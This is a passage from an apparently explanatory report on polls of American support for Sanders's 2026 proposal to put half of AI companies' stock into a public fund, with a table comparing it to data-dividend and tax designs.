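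### What the polls measured

Public support appears strong. For its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), the survey company Verasight questioned 1,690 American adults on 18 and 19 June, the day Sanders introduced his bill and the day after. It told half of them that "a Senator" had proposed making AI companies "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public". Of these 849 people, 69 per cent supported the proposal, 21 per cent strongly and 48 per cent somewhat. The other half read the same question with Sanders's name in it, and 64 per cent were in favour.

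The difference between the two groups is small enough that it could be chance. It was larger among Republicans, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), with 59 per cent supporting the plan when the question didn't name Sanders, a socialist, and 48 per cent still supporting it when it did.

Stanciuc (2026) acknowledges in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* that the wording probably raised the figure. The question offered no "not sure" option, so people had to choose a side. When the same survey offered that option on other AI questions, between 33 and 56 per cent chose it. The 2019 poll on data dividends did allow people to have no view. Among those with a view, support was 62 per cent, not much lower than the 69 per cent for Sanders's plan.

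The question also left out the government's votes, the break-up of companies such as Google and any possible cost to investment or pensions. It described the fund as belonging to "the American public" rather than the government. That wording may matter, because a CNBC poll listed in Opinion Today (2026) found voters wary of government ownership in companies.

A dividend may be more popular than ownership. In July, Verasight asked 1,000 adults which of seven AI policies they would request from state or federal policymakers. The most popular, at 39.9 per cent, was a tax on AI companies and data centres to pay everyone a dividend (Verasight, *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI*, 2026). Only 8.7 per cent wanted policymakers to do nothing. This is better evidence of demand than the 69 per cent, because people had to pick the idea from a list of alternatives.

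### The old obstacles

The table shows how the obstacles that data dividends faced apply to the three designs. Voluntary stakes are assumed to be 5 per cent of each company.

| Obstacle | Sanders's bill | Voluntary stakes | Vincent's tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small payments | Mostly removed, if the fund can raise cash | Remains, at about $100 a year | Unknown without a tax rate |
| No clear owner of the data | Removed | Removed | Mostly removed, by shifting the burden of proof |
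| A few companies against millions of people | Worse | Mostly removed | Remains |
| Price on privacy | Removed | Removed | Mostly removed |
| Law in the way | Serious constitutional challenges | Congress's permission probably needed | Untested |
| No firm plan | Removed | Remains | Partly removed |
| Free service in return | Little force | Little force | Little force |

The bill addresses the privacy groups' main complaint because its payments don't depend on a person's own data. But companies could still collect as much personal data as before, and half of the income from it would belong to the government.

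Companies would oppose a public AI fund far more strongly than a data dividend. Glazer's fee of about $500 million a year was enough to draw opposition from technology trade groups. Sanders's tax would cost shareholders $7 trillion, including employees, pension funds and anyone with savings in the stock market. The public would also have much more reason to support the fund, at $1,000 a year each instead of $13, but nobody would receive the $1,000 until AI companies began to pay dividends or the commission agreed to sell shares.
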